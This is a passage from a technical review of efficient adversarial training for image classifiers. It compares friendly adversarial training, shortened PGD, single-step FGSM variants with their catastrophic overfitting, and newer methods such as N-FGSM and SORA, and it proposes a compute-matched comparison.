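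The time saved also depends on how the program handles a batch, because a graphics processor runs the attack on all the pictures in a batch together. If finished pictures stay in the batch, the attack continues until the last one is done. In a batch of 128 pictures, of which 40% survive on average, at least one almost always needs all ten steps, so early stopping saves almost no time. If finished pictures are removed, the remaining steps run on smaller batches, which a processor usually handles less efficiently, so the time still falls proportionally less than the number of passes.

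The attack function in the code for *Friendly Adversarial Training* returns labels along with the altered pictures. This would be unnecessary if every picture kept its place in the batch, so the function probably removes pictures as they finish. The training loop records the time and the number of backward passes, but the paper's efficiency plots show only the passes.

### Fewer steps for every picture

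The simplest alternative to FAT with an average of four steps is PGD-4, which uses the same five passes and doesn't need to check for mistakes. Every picture in the batch takes the same number of steps, so reducing the number of passes shortens training more reliably than it does with FAT. Each step must be at least a quarter of the ball's radius for the attack to reach the edge.

Training with a shorter attack may reduce robustness only slightly. On handwritten digits, Johnson and Rim trained one network with PGD-3 and another with PGD-40, allowing changes of up to 7.5% of a picture's Euclidean length. Under AutoAttack with the same limit, the PGD-3 network had 96.15% accuracy and the PGD-40 network 96.64%. With twice the limit, the gap grew to 3.5 points. An epoch with 40 steps took about eight times as long as one with three. CIFAR-10 is harder than handwritten digits, so these figures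 don't show that PGD-3 or PGD-4 would do equally well there.

Free adversarial training saves passes by using each gradient twice, once to alter the pictures and once to update the network, so the attack needs no passes of its own. It repeats this several times on the same batch before moving on. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, however, free training was less accurate on clean pictures and less robust than N-FGSM, which took about the same time.

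### One step and catastrophic overfitting

The separate attack that needs the least compute is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of the full radius. Each update takes two passes, but training may end in catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse of accuracy under PGD. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and found that, around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

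FGSM finds the worst point in the ball only if the gradient is the same throughout it. Training with FGSM can therefore curve the loss surface so that a full-length step lands on a harmless point, while other points in the ball still fool the network. *SORA* gives the example of a network trained with steps of 8/255 that resists a one-step attack of 6/255 but often fails against one of 2/255.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure the bending with gradient alignment:

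$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\eta$ is random noise within the ball, and the cosine compares the directions of the two gradients. The alignment is 1 if the loss is linear in the ball and near 0 if the gradients are almost unrelated. The alignment dropped sharply when the network collapsed. Their method, GradAlign, adds a term to the training loss that keeps the alignment high. This prevents the collapse, but differentiating through a gradient makes training slow.

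A widely used alternative, FGSM-RS, starts the single step from a random point in the ball. Its inventors thought it worked by making the attacks more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found a simpler reason: a random start followed by a projection back into the ball makes the change shorter on average. At 8/255, with the usual step, its Euclidean length is about that of a plain FGSM step of 7/255. To test this, they trained with plain FGSM at 7/255 and got 45.35% accuracy under a strong PGD attack, compared with 45.60% for FGSM-RS and 36.35% for plain FGSM at 8/255. They stopped each run before it collapsed.

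Weakening the attack by an eighth therefore raised robustness by nine points. A shorter step stays where the gradient still predicts the loss well, which is enough to explain this result without cross-over mixture. The remedy works only at moderate radii. FGSM-RS raised the largest radius at which training succeeded from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under attack was zero. At 16/255, even a run stopped in time had only 22.24% accuracy, against 30.65% for PGD-10.

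FAT also gives many pictures only one or two steps, but it is probably less prone to this collapse. Each step covers less than a quarter of the usual radius, and the attack continues for longer on pictures that the model still classifies correctly after the first steps.

### Newer single-step methods

Later methods prevent the collapse with less compute than GradAlign. N-FGSM, from 2022, uses stronger noise and doesn't trim the result back to the ball. LIET, from 2025, removes information about the label during training. GAT is perhaps the most direct competitor to FAT, because it combines high clean accuracy with low compute. It reaches 85.10% clean accuracy and 49.15% under AutoAttack. This compares well with the best friendly ResNet-18 in Pang and colleagues' controlled test, which reached 86.5% and 46.6%, but that test did not use weight averaging. GAT is less dependable on harder data.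 On Tiny-ImageNet it had 11.33% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 19.77% for PGD with weight averaging and 19.88% for LIET.

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, prevent the collapse by changing the shape of the attack. If $g$ is the gradient, their method, $l^p$-FGSM, changes colour value $j$ by

$$\delta_j = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(g_j)\left(\frac{|g_j|}{\lVert g\rVert_q}\right)^{q-1}, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

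As $p$ grows without limit, this becomes FGSM, which moves every value by $\epsilon$. With a smaller $p$, values with small gradients move less. Even if all 3,072 gradients of a CIFAR-10 picture have the same size, $p=32$ moves each value by only 78% of $\epsilon$. No fixed $p$ worked well everywhere, since a low $p$ gave little robustness and a high $p$ led to collapse.

The method therefore chooses $p$ for each picture, using the ratio $(\lVert g\rVert_1/\lVert g\rVert_2)^2$. The ratio is 3,072 if all the gradient's entries have the same size and 1 if only one is nonzero. Mehouachi and Jabari found that the ratio drops at the onset of catastrophic overfitting, so the method lowers $p$ when the ratio is low, which weakens the attack. Like FAT, the method adapts the attack to each picture, but it uses how evenly the gradient is spread across its entries rather than whether the model has made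 a mistake.

Training with the basic version of $l^p$-FGSM takes 1.02 times as long as with FGSM. With a noisy start and an added consistency term, $l^p$-FGSM reached 49.62% accuracy against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 under Pan and Yao's protocol, but the training time may not hold with these additions. On ImageNet at 6/255, $l^p$-FGSM had 19.79% accuracy under a strong PGD attack, N-FGSM had 17.12% and FGSM had collapsed to 0.08%. The accuracy figures for N-FGSM and FGSM come from an earlier paper.

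*SORA*, a 2026 paper, adjusts the length of the step during training. Its method, also called SORA, checks how far the gradient at the altered picture still points along the attack's direction. It keeps a running average $v$ of this agreement, which is 1 if the loss is linear, and sets the maximum step for the next batch to

$$\alpha^* = \min\Big\{2\epsilon,\ \frac{0.02}{1-v}\Big\}$$

At $\epsilon=8/255$, this allows steps of 16/255 when the loss is nearly linear, about 10/255 when $v$ is 0.5 and 5/255 when $v$ is zero. Training then picks a separate random step between zero and $\alpha^*$ for each colour value. The check adds almost no compute, because training has already computed both gradients.

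On CIFAR-10 the step stayed at its maximum for nearly the whole run, so the adjustment hardly mattered. It mattered greatly on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, where removing it cut SORA's accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.56% to 17.23%. Under AutoAttack on PathMNIST, SORA had 35.54% accuracy and N-FGSM had 1.90%. SORA's lead over N-FGSM was smaller on ImageNet-100, at 18.56% against 15.52%.

SORA used the same settings on every dataset, while the older methods used the best settings from earlier papers. A search for better settings found none that made the older methods work well on both PathMNIST and CIFAR-10. A method that takes 32 minutes per run needs much more compute in total if each new dataset requires a search, and FAT's schedule for $\tau$ could also need one.

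### Training without an attack

Johnson and Rim's method needs no gradients with respect to the picture. For each layer, it takes the change that the ReLUs make to the layer's values and sends it through the remaining layers without their ReLUs. It then adds a random multiple of the result to the network's output and penalises the network if the prediction changes. Johnson and Rim call this a low-rank Householder expansion, after the reflections they use to describe a ReLU layer.

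An epoch takes 12.7 seconds, about the same as with PGD-3, while an epoch with PGD-40 takes 8.7 times as long. The next table shows accuracy under AutoAttack on handwritten digits, with the attack radius given as a fraction of the image's Euclidean norm.

| Radius | Ordinary training | Householder penalty | PGD-3 | PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 99.10% | 99.20% | 99.17% | 99.16% |
| 2% | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
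| 7.5% | 88.40% | 94.94% | 96.15% | 96.64% |
| 15% | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

The penalty does about as well as PGD-3 up to a radius of 2%, but an undefended network is almost as accurate at those radii, so there is little robustness to gain. At larger radii, where adversarial training makes a clear difference, PGD-3 does better for about the same time per epoch.

The penalised network was also the best of 25 runs with different starting weights, chosen by validation accuracy. Per epoch, those 25 runs together take almost three times as long as one PGD-40 run. If the PGD networks were not selected in a similar way, the penalised network no longer saves time once all 25 runs are counted.

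### What extra compute buys

Using any passes that FAT saves to train for more epochs on the same pictures may not help, because robust overfitting can make a longer run worse. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) studied networks with certified robustness, meaning that a proof rules out any successful attack within the radius. With the dataset fixed, both clean and certified accuracy levelled off as training went on. A larger network or new pictures may be a better use of the saved passes.

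Bartoldson and colleagues studied how to divide a compute budget between network size and amount of data. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, and fitted formulas that predict the loss under attack from network size and the amount and quality of the data. With good synthetic data, it was best to increase network size and the amount of data at about the same rate. The previous record-holding network was too large for its data. A network less than a third of its size, trained with the same compute, reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the larger one.

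Accuracy under attack rises slowly with compute. Their best network, which led RobustBench in April 2026, reached 73.71% with over $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. The formulas predict a ceiling near 90%, about the same as human accuracy on the attacked pictures, and the team estimate that reaching it would take about $10^{30}$ operations. That is roughly 16 points for a billion times the compute, or less than two points for each tenfold increase. The first tenfold increases should add more than the last, but on average a doubling adds only about half a point. FAT lost about two points under AutoAttack in the controlled test, so at this scale halving the training compute would probably not make up for the loss.

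The formulas cannot show which method does better for the same compute, because all the runs used the TRADES loss with the same ten-step attack. They describe the trade-off between network size and data, but not the number of attack steps. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) had begun this line of work. According to *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), both vision studies concluded that scale alone is not a full solution.

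One finding supports using milder attacks on very robust networks. Bartoldson's team had three members check the 2,629 attacked pictures that fooled the best network, also using the language model GPT-4, and judged 727 of them invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Preliminary results suggest that attacks during training can also produce such pictures. Training a model to give them their original labels teaches it a mistake, and stopping the attack early might avoid some of these cases.

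### The missing comparison

Neither Pan and Yao's benchmark nor the SORA experiments include friendly adversarial training (FAT). Both concern "fast adversarial training", which SORA also abbreviates to FAT, so searching for the abbreviation can mislead. Zhang and colleagues compared the number of passes FAT needs only with the number that full-length attacks need, and the controlled test under AutoAttack gave both methods the same number of epochs.

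A proper test would fix the number of passes per training picture but let each method use them differently. The table shows how many epochs three budgets would allow.

| Attack in training | Passes per update | 110 passes | 330 passes | 1,100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 11 | 10 epochs | 30 | 100 |
| FAT, if it averages four steps | 5 | 22 | 66 | 220 |
| PGD-4 | 5 | 22 | 66 | 220 |
| PGD-2 | 3 | 37 | 110 | 367 |
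| N-FGSM or SORA | 2 | 55 | 165 | 550 |

FAT's runs should end when the passes run out, since the average number it uses changes during training. Every method needs weight averaging and a learning-rate schedule that fits the length of its run. Each method should also get the same number of passes for trial runs, which FAT could use to tune $\tau$ and the others to tune the training radius or step size. The rest of the design can follow the control proposed earlier, which compares networks under AutoAttack at equal clean accuracy. Recording training time as well would show whether FAT's saving in passes also saves time on real hardware.

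Another useful comparison would be a version of PGD that picks the number of steps for each picture at random from the numbers FAT used in the same epoch. It would use as much compute as FAT and have the same mixture of short and long attacks, but the length of an attack would not depend on the model's mistakes. If FAT did better than both this version and PGD-4, stopping at the first mistake would be a good use of compute. If all three did equally well, PGD-4 would be preferable because it is simpler.
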